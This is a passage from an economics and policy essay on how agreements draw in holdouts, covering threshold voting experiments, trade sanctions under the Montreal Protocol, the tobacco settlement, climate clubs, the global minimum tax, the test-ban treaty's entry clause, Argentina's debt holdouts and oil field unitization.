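| Payoff to each member if three join | 23.3 | 38.3 |
| Payoff to the outsider if three join | 44 | 59 |
| Payoff to each player if all four join | 31.5 | 51.5 |
| Votes that passed with three willing | 23% | 37% |
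| Votes that passed with all four willing | 69% | 91% |

Three willing players would always have gained by forming the organization without the fourth, but they usually voted against it. Of the organizations that did form, 83 per cent included all four players when the return was lower, and 68 per cent did when it was higher.

These refusals made staying out worse, on average, than joining. If a player knows that the other three are willing to join, and nobody contributes after a failed vote, then at the rates in the table joining is worth about 28 points on average at the lower return, and staying out about 25.5. At the higher return, the figures are about 49 and 35. The players thus enforced something close to an all-or-nothing clause without having written one.

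Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this mainly to a dislike of unfairness. In an organization of three, each member ends up about 21 points behind the outsider at either return. Accepting that gap gains each member only 3.3 points at the lower return but 18.3 at the higher one, which fits players' greater willingness to go ahead at the higher return. Some players may instead have voted an organization down in the hope that the outsider would join next time, since they met the same people for 20 rounds.

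The option of forming an organization raised average contributions from 5.0 points to 10.6 at the lower return. At the higher return, contributions rose from 12.4 to 14.1, which could have been due to chance. Failed votes may also have lowered contributions at the higher return. Players contributed an average of 8.5 points after a failed vote, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option, though the evidence for this difference is weaker.

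Governments sometimes react similarly. In 2006, according to Kosfeld and colleagues, a Dutch advisory council recommended against following the Kyoto targets too strictly, partly because large countries such as the United States had not ratified. But most industrialized countries went ahead without the United States, which the laboratory groups would have been less likely to do.

### Tests of explicit thresholds

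McEvoy and colleagues let players set the threshold themselves, with groups of six voting each round on how many had to join. Each player then decided whether to join, and could see how many others had already joined or declined. A player either kept 10 points or gave them up, which earned each of the six players an average of 4.5 points.

In half of the six-player groups, every contribution counted, so full membership was best. These groups set the threshold for a binding agreement at six members in 86 of 120 rounds, and everybody joined in 82 of those. In the other groups, contributions beyond the third added nothing. A three-member agreement would have left each member with 13.5 points instead of 10, and each of the three outsiders with 23.5. These groups set the threshold at three in 59 of 120 rounds, and the agreement failed in 31 of those. In 18 of the failures, the player who blocked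 the agreement had voted for the threshold of three.

McEvoy and colleagues suggest that such a player hoped to be one of the outsiders and would rather have no agreement than be a member while others free-ride. Reputation within the group may explain some of the blocking, but players also block profitable agreements when the experimenters reshuffle the groups every round. Sometimes the groups required all six players to join when three would have been enough. Each player then earned 13.5 points, the same as a member of a group of three, but nobody earned the 23.5 points that an outsider would have.

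The groups that needed everyone to join achieved about 80 per cent of the possible gain, while those that needed only half their members achieved about a third. This counts against the view that an agreement works once enough members have joined. A threshold of three was the efficient choice in the second case, but it failed because the members who had to contribute could see which others would contribute nothing.

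An earlier experiment by McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008) also found that requiring everyone to join raised contributions. But contributions fell when members could break their promises and had to pay for enforcement themselves.

### Larger groups

All these groups were small. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation*, repeated the four-player experiment with groups of eight and twelve. They set the payoffs so that an organization containing a given share of the group, such as three quarters, was equally profitable at every group size. Groups of four formed an organization 41 per cent of the time, groups of eight 15 per cent and groups of twelve 11 per cent.

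About one person in five always voted against an organization that most of the group, but not everyone, had agreed to join. Such people were no more common in larger groups, but one of them was enough to stop an organization. If one person in five votes this way, the chance of at least one such vote is 49 per cent among three willing players and 91 per cent among eleven. If an organization of eleven had formed in a group of twelve, each member would have had 21 points instead of 10.

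After members rejected an organization because of an outsider, that outsider agreed to join in the next round 45 per cent of the time in small groups, but only 28 per cent of the time in larger ones. Just 2 per cent of the organizations proposed in groups of twelve included everybody.

A threat to dissolve is useful only if the holdout gives way, and in large groups holdouts seldom did. A threshold somewhat below full membership might have helped. If nine out of twelve had been enough, the few who objected to outsiders could have stayed out while the others went ahead.

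It is unclear how far these findings apply to governments or companies. The volunteers in Amsterdam earned about €24 each for two hours, and a government may be less willing to give up a valuable treaty out of resentment.

### When a conditional promise works

The members' threat not to proceed is believable even without resentment if they would gain nothing by going ahead. In the earlier example of five firms that choose their output, a cartel of four earns its members no more than having no cartel. They have no reason to proceed without the fifth firm, so it joins, because it would earn 180 in a cartel of all five and only 100 with no cartel. A high offset rate makes an all-or-nothing clause believable because it leaves members little to gain from a partial agreement. A goal that depends on the weakest effort has the same effect, since four members would waste their effort if the fifth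 made none.

When each member's effort adds to the total and outsiders do little to undo it, members can do well without a holdout, and the holdout knows this. In that case, a better threshold is the smallest membership that can reach the goal. In the pollution example of the previous section, that was 60 or 80 per cent of the activity, depending on how outsiders responded. A threshold of 55 per cent would bring into force an agreement too small to reach its target, while one of 95 per cent would let a party with 6 per cent of emissions block an agreement that could reach it.

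Members also have to be able to see who has refused. Ratification is public, and the Montreal and Kyoto thresholds used shares from a past year, which countries could no longer change. Conditions that depend on what outsiders are doing now are harder to apply. Under the 1936 naval treaty, everyone could see that Japan had not accepted the gun limit by the deadline, but the members spent months trying to find out how large its new battleships were.

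A party that is content to have no agreement will not join, even if its refusal is visible and the threat that the agreement will fail without it is believable. Britain's refusal kept the 1897 ban on killing seals at sea from taking effect, but Britain lost little it wanted because its Canadian sealers could keep hunting.

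## Pressure and payment that brought outsiders in

A party that is content without an agreement may still join one if others penalize it for staying out or pay it to take part. On this view, universal participation results from good design, and a treaty that fails to attract outsiders probably had the wrong terms.

Let F be the gain from free riding, meaning what an outsider gets by staying out less what it would get as a member. Let P be the penalty for staying out and S the payment for joining. The outsider joins if

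F < P + S

A penalty can be a tariff, a tax, or the loss of something the outsider needs (for an AI developer, perhaps advanced chips or legal permission to operate). The members must also prefer to carry it out. If imposing the penalty costs them C and brings them a benefit of B, they will do so only if

B > C

In the five-player restraint game, the last outsider gets 16.5 by staying out of the agreement and would get 12.5 by joining, so F is 4. Any penalty above 4 would keep all five players in the agreement.

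A payment works less well in that game. When the fifth player joins, each of the other four goes from 9 to 12.5, so together they could easily pay it a little over 4 to join. But each would then have about 11.5 and could get 16.5 by leaving, so each would rather stay out and wait for an offer. Barrett argues that payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation a self-enforcing agreement can sustain. They are more useful when the parties differ, because a country that badly wants the agreement can pay one that doesn't without being tempted to stay out itself.

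Anybody who leaves faces a penalty, which may cost the members very little. Barrett points out that if a trade sanction works well as a deterrent, members never have to impose it.

### When a trade ban attracts members

Refusing to trade with outsiders hurts both sides, so a ban can repel countries from a small treaty and attract them to a large one. Suppose ten identical countries all trade with each other, trade with each partner is worth 1, and free riding is worth 3. A country that joins when k others have joined keeps those k partners. If it stays out, it keeps the 9 − k countries that are also outside. It gains by joining if

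k − (9 − k) > 3

which is true only when at least seven others are already members. Before that, a country that joins gives up too much trade.

A minimum-participation clause solves this problem if the treaty and its trade ban take effect only when eight of the ten countries have ratified. The last two then gain by joining, and all ten keep trading as before. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that a credible threat of sanctions can sustain full cooperation if such a clause coordinates governments' actions.

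### The Montreal Protocol's terms

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe to handle and useful in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foams and electronics factories. They also destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, and they do the same damage wherever they are released. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required members to halve their use of five CFCs by the late 1990s. Later revisions required a complete phase-out, which developed countries had to finish by the end of 1995.

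The treaty text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), set 1 January 1989 as the earliest starting date. The treaty could start only once its members accounted for two thirds of world consumption. American industry used about a third of the world's CFCs, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), so the treaty could hardly have started without the United States. This threshold also ensured that the trade ban would begin with a large bloc behind it. The members met it in time, and the treaty took effect on that date.

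From 1990, members could not import the main CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export them to non-members. A ban on importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, followed in 1992 and 1993. The treaty also required members to consider a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which would have covered much of the electronics industry. From 1993, exports to non-members counted as the exporter's own consumption, so exporting countries had a reason to persuade their customers to join.

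A country that hadn't signed could be exempted from the import bans if it kept to the limits and reported its data, so the bans penalized free riding rather than the refusal to sign. Barrett thinks sanctions are acceptable only if they work this way, because some countries damage the environment but have no interest of their own in protecting it.

He also explains why the threat was credible. Without a ban, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty, and members would have cut their own output only to buy from abroad. Blocking those imports kept members' cuts effective and protected their companies' sales. In the notation above, the risk of leakage raised B. Because leakage makes a treaty less effective, the risk of it can give members a reason to enforce the treaty.

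The treaty also made joining cheaper for poorer countries. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person could delay its cuts by ten years. In June 1990, members meeting in London agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs of phasing out the chemicals. The OECD puts the fund's budget at $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China, then $510 million and $540 million for the next two three-year periods.

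### What brought countries into the ozone treaty

The figures below are counts from the list of members in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*. They include the European Union and leave out states that no longer exist.

| End of year | Members | Joined that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 52 | – |
| 1990 | 65 | 13 |
| 1991 | 73 | 8 |
| 1992 | 96 | 23 |
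| 1993 | 130 | 34 |
| Now | 198 | – |

The argument that money brought countries in rests largely on China and India. Together they had nearly 40 per cent of the world's population, and their use of refrigerators was about to grow quickly. Both made clear that they would join only if they received enough financial help. China joined in June 1991, a year after the London meeting, and India in June 1992.

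Money seems to have mattered less to other developing countries. According to the treaty database, more than 20 of them, including Egypt, Nigeria, Malaysia, Thailand and Venezuela, had joined by the end of 1989, when the treaty offered them only the grace period and a general promise of assistance. This contradicts the OECD report, which says that very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the London meeting.

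South Korea is the best evidence that the trade ban brought outsiders in. It made 36 per cent of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put its costs of adapting far above what the fund was likely to pay. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and it joined in February 1992 after the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets.

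The threatened ban on Korea's electronics turned out to be unenforceable. In 1993 the treaty's expert panel reported that nobody could detect whether a factory had cleaned its circuit boards with CFCs, and members dropped the idea. Korea had already joined the year before. A threat may work if the outsider has to decide before anyone finds out whether it can be carried out.

Membership grew fastest in 1992 and 1993, as the export ban and the ban on products took effect. This fits Brack's conclusion that the trade provisions contributed significantly to attracting signatories. But the interim fund became permanent in December 1992, so countries may also have joined for the money.

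A third explanation is that countries soon had little to gain from staying out. DuPont, the leading American CFC producer, announced in October 1986 that with the right incentives it could sell substitutes in volume within five years. Many substitutes turned out cheaper than expected, and some saved money. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, which cut its costs by over $300,000 a year. A country that kept using CFCs risked being left with an obsolete industry.

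Cheap substitutes and a strong interest in avoiding skin cancer can explain why rich countries joined the ozone treaty with little pressure. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2019) contrasts the United States Senate's unanimous approval of that treaty with its 95–0 vote against the approach taken at Kyoto. The United States had a different F in each case.

The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effects of the causes. It suggests that the fund first brought in China and India, which left so little of the world market outside that the trade ban gave practically every other country a reason to join. By 1997 the countries still outside had a combined population of about 120 million and no significant CFC industry.

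Barrett gives the payments a more limited role. In his view, they shifted the difficulty to rich countries, because the treaty now had to make them pay as well as cut their own emissions. But he says the payments also made the threat of sanctions fair to poor countries, which may have helped make the threat acceptable.

Some countries could join without cutting consumption immediately. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and related chemicals fell by 88 per cent in the European Union but rose by 95 per cent in China and 193 per cent in India, as the grace period allowed. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis of the treaty, calls the grace period a cause of instability. A country could, in principle, have collected payments for ten years and left when its own cuts were due, but the treaty database records no withdrawals.

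In 2016 members reused this design in the Kigali Amendment, which reduces hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. Its restrictions on trade with outsiders depend on enough countries having joined. Barrett and others argue in the Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* that this makes ratification attractive to every country. In *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022) found that countries that opened up to trade ratified amendments to the ozone treaty faster, as one would expect if market access is part of the attraction.

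### The tobacco settlement

The American tobacco settlement gave outsiders a cost advantage but included measures intended to remove it. In November 1998 the four largest cigarette makers (Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard) settled claims by 46 states for the cost of treating sick smokers. They accepted limits on advertising and agreed to make annual payments indefinitely, expected to total about $206 billion over the first 25 years. Each company's payment depended on how many cigarettes it sold, so the settlement worked much like a tax. The companies promptly raised their prices by 45 cents a pack.

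A company that had not signed owed nothing and could undercut those that had. To encourage smaller makers to sign, the settlement let those that joined within 90 days pay nothing on sales up to their 1998 market share, or up to 125 per cent of their 1997 share if that was greater.

The states passed escrow laws for manufacturers that stayed out. For every cigarette they sold, they had to deposit money at a rate of about 19 cents a pack in 1999, rising to about 34 cents in 2003 and 38 cents from 2007, before adjustment for inflation. The deposit stayed in the account for 25 years in case the state won a lawsuit against the company. Otherwise the company got the money back, and it received the interest in the meantime. A deposit was therefore cheaper than a payment, though a small firm might struggle to spare the cash.

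The states had to want to enforce these laws, and the settlement gave them a reason. If the participating companies lost more than 2 percentage points of market share, and an independent consultant found that the settlement was a significant cause, their annual payment fell. For moderate losses the reduction was three per cent for every further point lost. A loss of 8 points would thus cut the payment by

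(8 − 2) × 3 = 18 per cent

which was more than $1 billion in a typical year. This was the adjustment for non-participating manufacturers. A state that had diligently enforced its escrow law was exempt, and its share of the reduction fell on states that had not.

The escrow laws had a loophole that let an outsider reclaim any deposit above what the state would have received from it under the settlement. Suppose a state was entitled to 2 per cent of all settlement payments, and an outsider sold its whole output there. If the company had joined, the state would have received only 2 per cent of its payments, so the company could reclaim roughly 98 per cent of its deposit. Outsiders that concentrated their sales in a few states could recover most of their deposits.

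Outsiders sold less than 0.5 per cent of American cigarettes in 1997 but about 8 per cent in 2003. The original four companies lost more market share than the outsiders gained, because some small makers that had joined with exemptions also grew. From about 2003 most states closed the loophole. They also published lists of approved brands and banned the sale of others, so a company could no longer ignore the escrow law and hope to escape a lawsuit. The outsiders' share fell to around 6 per cent by 2006.

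Outsiders' share rose and then partly fell, which fits the joining condition. While the refund was available, P was close to zero for a company that chose its states carefully, so staying out was profitable. Closing the loophole raised P and stopped outsiders' share from growing, but some companies still stayed out. Federal taxes, cheap imports and sales on tribal land also affected these shares.

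Enforcement remained uneven. In 2013, arbitrators who had examined 15 states' conduct in 2003 found that six had not been diligent. Their decision came ten years after the sales in question, which must have weakened the incentive to enforce.

The public has a less clear reason to want such a penalty here than in the ozone case. The penalty stopped outsiders from undoing a price rise that discouraged smoking, but it also protected the largest cigarette companies from competition.

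### Climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar approach for greenhouse gases in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Each member would maintain a minimum domestic price on carbon dioxide emissions, through a tax or tradable permits, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever their carbon content.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divided the world into 15 regions. He tried target prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton, and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no substantial club was stable. At a price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all the regions. A price of $50 required a higher tariff, and at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff fell well short of bringing in every region.

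A hypothetical example shows why the required tariff rises so steeply. Suppose a country would cut its emissions by 2 million tons for each dollar added to the carbon price. It makes the cheapest cuts first, so the average cut costs half the carbon price. The country also exports $200 billion a year to club members, and its exporters bear half of any tariff.

| Carbon price per ton | Emissions cut | Annual cost of the cuts | Tariff that would cost as much |
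|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 50 million tons | $0.6 billion | 0.6% |
| $50 | 100 million tons | $2.5 billion | 2.5% |
| $100 | 200 million tons | $10 billion | 10% |

Doubling the carbon price doubles both the emissions cuts and their average cost, so the required tariff quadruples. A club can therefore enforce modest targets with a low tariff, but ambitious ones may need tariffs high enough to disrupt trade. This is a serious limitation, since the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a ton of carbon dioxide causes about $190 in damage.

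A uniform tariff puts more pressure on outsiders than a tax on the carbon in imports, which the European Union has begun to charge on steel, cement and some other goods. The carbon tax discourages production from moving abroad, but it doesn't reach most of an outside country's emissions, because they come from goods and services the country uses at home.

The most important objection is that outsiders may retaliate, since Nordhaus assumes in his main results that they don't. A small tariff can benefit a large importing bloc because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep selling there, so members would often want to impose one. If outsiders impose tariffs in return, C rises and the members may prefer to back down.

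*Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) modelled a harsher penalty, a complete embargo, among countries that differ in how much fuel they use and how badly pollution harms them. The threat stabilized an otherwise unstable global agreement in some cases, but in others it was unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive.

Barrett has been more sceptical about trade penalties for the climate than for the ozone layer. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett warned that strong penalties might lack credibility and legitimacy, and proposed separate agreements on individual gases instead. CFCs came from one small industry, but making almost anything releases greenhouse gases, so a climate penalty would have to cover nearly all trade. It might also break World Trade Organization rules, which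 generally forbid members to discriminate against each other. The ozone treaty's penalties were never tested against those rules because no country complained.

No group of countries has yet tried Nordhaus's tariff, so the evidence for it comes from models. The ozone treaty is an encouraging precedent, but its members could offer cheap substitutes for the chemicals it restricted.

### The global minimum tax

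In October 2021, more than 130 governments agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. They feared that a country that applied the minimum would lose investment to one that did not, so the agreement included a way to tax the profits of companies based in countries that had not joined.

If a company pays less than 15 per cent tax in a country, that country may collect the difference itself. If it doesn't, the country where the company has its headquarters may do so. If neither does, other countries where the company operates may collect the money under the undertaxed profits rule. They divide it according to each one's share of the company's employees and physical assets.

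Suppose a company earns €200 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, leaving aside the deduction the rules allow for wages and equipment. The country collects €10 million, and other governments collect another €20 million. If the country raised its own rate to 15 per cent, it would collect all €30 million and the company would pay no more than before. The country therefore gains little by staying out and forgoes €20 million in revenue. Members gain revenue by imposing the penalty, so their threat to impose it looks unusually credible.

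This worked on many low-tax countries. Switzerland, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Bermuda all introduced a 15 per cent tax on large multinationals, though low rates had been much of their appeal.

The United States had supported the 2021 agreement, but Congress never passed the law needed to carry it out. American minimum taxes did not apply the 15 per cent test country by country. The undertaxed profits rule could in time have allowed other governments to tax American companies even on profits earned in America, if tax credits had reduced their rate there below 15 per cent. When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he declared that the agreement had no force in the United States and ordered officials to prepare a response to foreign taxes on American companies.

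Congress then considered a provision, section 899, that would have raised taxes on investors and companies from countries using such rules. The extra rate would have started at 5 percentage points and risen by 5 a year to a maximum of 20. In June 2025 the other members of the G7 accepted that American groups should be exempt, and Congress dropped the provision.

On 5 January 2026 the wider group of governments negotiating the tax, by then almost 150, endorsed the exemption. From that year, multinationals headquartered in a country whose tax system qualifies are exempt from both the undertaxed profits rule and the rule that lets a parent company's country collect on its foreign subsidiaries. The United States was initially the only country to qualify. American multinationals still have to pay a top-up tax to any country that collects one on profits earned within its borders.

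The penalty failed because the United States could make it too expensive to impose. Members stood to gain some revenue from American companies (B), but section 899 threatened their investors with a much larger loss, which raised C. The rule's design could not prevent this, because a rule can determine what members collect but not how an outsider responds.

### The four designs compared

| Case | Pressure or payment | Cost to an outsider | Result |
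|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | Trade ban, money and a ten-year delay for poorer countries | Loss of CFC supplies and of some export markets | Every state joined |
| Tobacco settlement | Escrow laws, and exemptions for early joiners | 19 to 38 cents a pack before inflation, refundable | Outsiders' share rose from under 0.5% to about 8%, then fell to about 6% |
| Climate club | Uniform tariff on imports | Up to 10% of the value of goods sold to members | Nearly full membership at low carbon prices, in a model only |
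| Global minimum tax | Members tax outsiders' undertaxed profits | Revenue goes to other governments | Many low-tax countries complied, but American groups won an exemption |

The ozone treaty never faced a powerful holdout. The United States, the European Community and Japan were all members when it took effect, and the countries still outside needed the members' markets far more than the members needed their goods. When the strongest parties join a treaty at the start, its members can threaten those outside, but strong parties that stay out may threaten the members instead, as happened over the minimum tax.

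Unlike pressure, payment doesn't provoke retaliation, and outsiders can more easily accept it without losing face. But members have to find the money, and generous terms for latecomers can encourage others to delay joining. The ozone fund was affordable partly because substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were cheap. When OPEC invited Russia to join its output cuts in 2016, it offered no payment, but Russia could expect to gain from a higher oil price.

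An exemption is also a concession, and it may be worth making if the agreement can work without the holdout. The minimum tax still puts pressure on low-tax countries, which can collect a top-up tax from American companies as well as others. But other governments may object to their own companies having to compete with exempt American ones, and demand the same terms.

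## The case against insisting on everyone

The governments behind the global minimum tax could exempt American companies and keep the rest of their agreement. If an agreement instead takes effect only when everyone has joined, its supporters have to meet the last holdout's terms or give up. Critics of requiring universal participation think that it rewards refusal, and that terms everyone will accept are often too weak to be worth having.

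The five-player restraint game illustrates how much a veto can be worth. If the agreement takes effect only when all five join, each of the other four loses 8 if one refuses, so together they would give up to 32 to get that player to join. But every player can hold out in this way, and the agreement is worth only 40 to the whole group. If each demands more than 8, they cannot all get what they ask.

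### The test ban and its forty-four states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 came close to giving every important state a veto. Its first article, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bans all nuclear explosions, not just weapon tests. The ban takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, these are the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, that had nuclear power or research reactors. Even if each state had been 95 per cent likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would have been only about 10 per cent.

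Thirty years later, nine of the required ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The treaty had 179 ratifications by August 2026, but it cannot enter into force without these nine.

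The clause may have hardened India's refusal. Britain, Russia and China, among others, wanted India on the list. India objected to being made a condition of the treaty without its consent, and it blocked the text in Geneva, where decisions required consensus. The treaty's supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote, but the text still required every listed country to join.

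Few of the nine have said what they want in return for ratifying, and several seem to be waiting for another country to act first. Pakistan is unlikely to join before India, Egypt has linked its ratification to Israel's joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many diplomats expect China to follow if the United States ratifies. A veto can therefore block an agreement even when no country is using it to win concessions.

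Nuclear testing has almost stopped even though some states never signed the test-ban treaty. The head of the organization that oversees the treaty told the General Assembly that there have been more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The rate fell from about 40 a year to about one every three years. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which never signed, carried out all the confirmed tests since the treaty opened for signature.

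The treaty only partly explains the decline in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union had last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and computer simulation has since made tests less useful to states that already have large arsenals. But signing has some legal weight even before a treaty takes effect. Under the Vienna Convention, a signatory should not defeat a treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it will not ratify.

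The main drawback of the clause is that nobody can carry out the treaty's on-site inspections until the treaty is in force. In late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which both deny. A lower threshold would have allowed inspections years ago, but only in states that had joined, so it would not necessarily have settled this dispute. Even if the clause had named only the five recognized nuclear powers, the treaty would still not be in force, since the United States and China have never ratified it.

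### What Argentina's holdouts earned

Creditors of a bankrupt country face a choice like that of the players in the restraint game. The country usually offers new bonds worth less than the old ones. If most creditors accept, the country may become better able to pay, and a creditor that refused can then demand full payment.

Argentina defaulted on $81.3 billion of bonds in December 2001. *Settling Sovereign Debt's "Trial of the Century"* (Cruces and Samples, 2016) counts 150 different bonds and over half a million bondholders. In 2005 Argentina offered an exchange that would cost them 73 per cent of what they were owed, about twice the average loss in such cases, and holders of 76 per cent of the debt accepted. A second exchange in 2010 raised participation to about 93 per cent and left roughly $6 billion of debt unexchanged.

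Argentina could not force the remaining creditors to accept the restructuring. Buchheit and Gulati explain in *Restructuring sovereign debt after NML v Argentina* that the traditional terms of New York bonds require every creditor's consent to change what the borrower pays. For years, though, the holdouts gained nothing by refusing. They won court judgments but could not collect, because most of a state's property abroad is immune from seizure.

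That changed after 2012, when a New York judge, Thomas Griesa, barred Argentina from paying the holders of its new bonds unless it also paid the litigants in full. The order also covered the banks that handled the payments. When it took effect in 2014, Argentina still refused to pay the litigants and so defaulted on its new bonds. The group that first won the ruling held only 0.6 per cent of the defaulted debt, as Guzman reports in *An analysis of Argentina's 2001 default resolution* (2016).

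In February 2016 a new Argentine government agreed to pay four American hedge funds $4.653 billion, about 75 per cent of what they claimed, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2016). One of them, NML Capital, received about $2.4 billion for bonds that Guzman estimates it had bought for $177 million. Guzman, a critic of the funds who later became Argentina's economy minister, had purchase dates for only 64 per cent of NML's bonds. But Cruces and Samples had calculated before the settlement that full payment would give investors in the bonds with the most holdouts eight to thirteen times their money on average.

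Most of that profit came from buying the bonds cheaply after the default. An original lender gained much less by holding out. The 2005 offer was initially worth about a third of the debt, but it included payments that rose with Argentina's economic growth. Cruces and Samples estimated that, ten years later, it was worth about half of what litigants with 2008 judgments were claiming. A settlement at 75 per cent of the claim was therefore worth perhaps one and a half times as much as the offer, before accounting for legal costs and years of uncertainty.

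The case supports the critics of unanimity, since the holdouts did well only after the court gave them something like a veto. Even holdouts that had never sued benefited, because Argentina offered them 150 per cent of the original value of their bonds.

To discourage creditors from waiting, Argentina had promised those who accepted its exchange that they could claim any better terms it voluntarily offered to others before the end of 2014. Such a promise makes joining early safer, but it can also make a dispute harder to end. According to Guzman, Argentina could not afford to pay the litigants while the promise lasted, because the other 93 per cent might have demanded the same.

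### Letting a majority bind the rest

A collective action clause allows a large majority of bondholders to change the terms for all of them. Financier Worldwide's *After the Argentine debt restructuring* dates the clause's widespread use to 2003, when Mexico included one in bonds under New York law. Bondholders who vote against an offer that passes can no longer keep their old bonds and sue for full payment.

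Argentina used such clauses in 2020 to restructure $65 billion of debt. Holders of 93.55 per cent of the eligible bonds accepted, and the clauses extended the deal to 99 per cent, according to Malay Mail's *Argentina defuses default crisis with 'massive' debt deal* (2020). The required majority was 85 per cent for bonds from the 2005 and 2010 exchanges and two thirds for newer ones (Buenos Aires Times' *Creditors overwhelmingly back government's debt restructuring offer*). Almost the same share had accepted Argentina's earlier offers by 2010, but the 2020 deal left very little debt to dispute. The new offer was also worth about 55 cents on the dollar, so creditors had less reason to refuse it.

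The clause has to count votes in a way that makes blocking expensive. Suppose approval requires 75 per cent of each bond issue. A fund can block a $400 million issue by buying a little over $100 million of it, and it may pay a fraction of that if the price has collapsed. Buchheit and Gulati point out that if the country insists on every issue approving, this one fund can stop the entire restructuring. Pooling votes across issues totalling $65 billion would raise the blocking stake to more than $16 billion. A model clause published in 2014 allows this pooling.

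Treaties can borrow this idea only in part. Anyone who buys a bond accepts its voting rule, but a state that has not joined a treaty has not agreed to be bound by its votes. Members can still bind one another by majority vote. Under the Montreal Protocol, two thirds of the members can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The decision binds every member, so one reluctant member cannot block stricter limits.

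### Owners who shared an oil field

A government can make a majority's decision binding on those who did not agree to it if everyone involved is subject to its laws. Some American states have done this for oil fields that lie under several owners' land.

When several owners share an oil field, each can keep whatever its own wells bring up, so each has reason to pump before its neighbours do. They drill more wells than the field needs and waste the underground pressure that pushes the oil out. Under unitization, one company runs the entire field and the owners share the profits by a formula. This can multiply the field's total output by two to five.

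The owners' private negotiations often broke down despite the large gains available. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) found this in a comparison of Oklahoma, Texas and federal land in Wyoming between 1948 and 1975. In 1975, only 38 per cent of Oklahoma's oil production and 20 per cent of Texas's came from fields that one company ran as a unit.

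The title of a companion paper, *Oil field unitization: contractual failure in the presence of imperfect information* by Wiggins and Libecap (1985), indicates one cause. Owners could not be sure how much oil lay under each lease, and each knew its own wells better than its neighbours did. If ten owners each honestly believe they have an eighth of the oil, their claims add up to 125 per cent. Unanimity would then require some owners to accept less than they think is fair. An owner with well-placed wells could also gain by staying out while its neighbours preserved the pressure.

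Oklahoma allows a majority, currently 63 per cent, to compel the other owners to take part. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* describes Oklahoma's law as the most liberal of any major oil state and Texas's as the most restrictive. Trade associations in Texas once drafted a new law, but it was never introduced, according to *Model Statute and Fieldwide Unitization References* from the IOGCC, an organization of oil-producing states.

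Oklahoma's higher share of joint production suggests that compulsion helped. But land ownership and the fields also differed between the two states, and most of Oklahoma's oil still came from fields without a complete unit. A majority rule lets owners compel the last few holdouts, but only after a majority has agreed on a formula.

On federal land in Wyoming, companies often agreed to share a field before anyone had drilled it. At that stage no company knew it had the best position, so none had a reason to demand special terms. It may therefore be easier to get everyone into an agreement before they know who will gain most from staying out.

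### When wide membership means weak terms

The need to satisfy everybody can weaken an agreement even if nobody sells a veto. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement usually gives members more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger penalties. States reluctant to accept those penalties can join only if the others soften the terms or tolerate violations. Downs and colleagues suggested that leaving such states out may be worthwhile, because the rest can then set a higher standard and enforce it.

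This could happen in the restraint game if one of the five players valued each unit of restraint at only 0.4, while the other four still valued it at 1. If everyone had to provide the same amount, the reluctant player would prefer 2 units each. It would then get a payoff of 2, and each of the others would get 8.

If the four go ahead without the reluctant player and provide 4 units each, they get 8.4 each. The reluctant player provides only 0.4 units and gets 6.48, so it is better off outside too. Requiring everyone to join on equal terms therefore harms even the player that the rule allows to set those terms. This assumes that the four keep to their agreement, even though any one of them would still gain by leaving.

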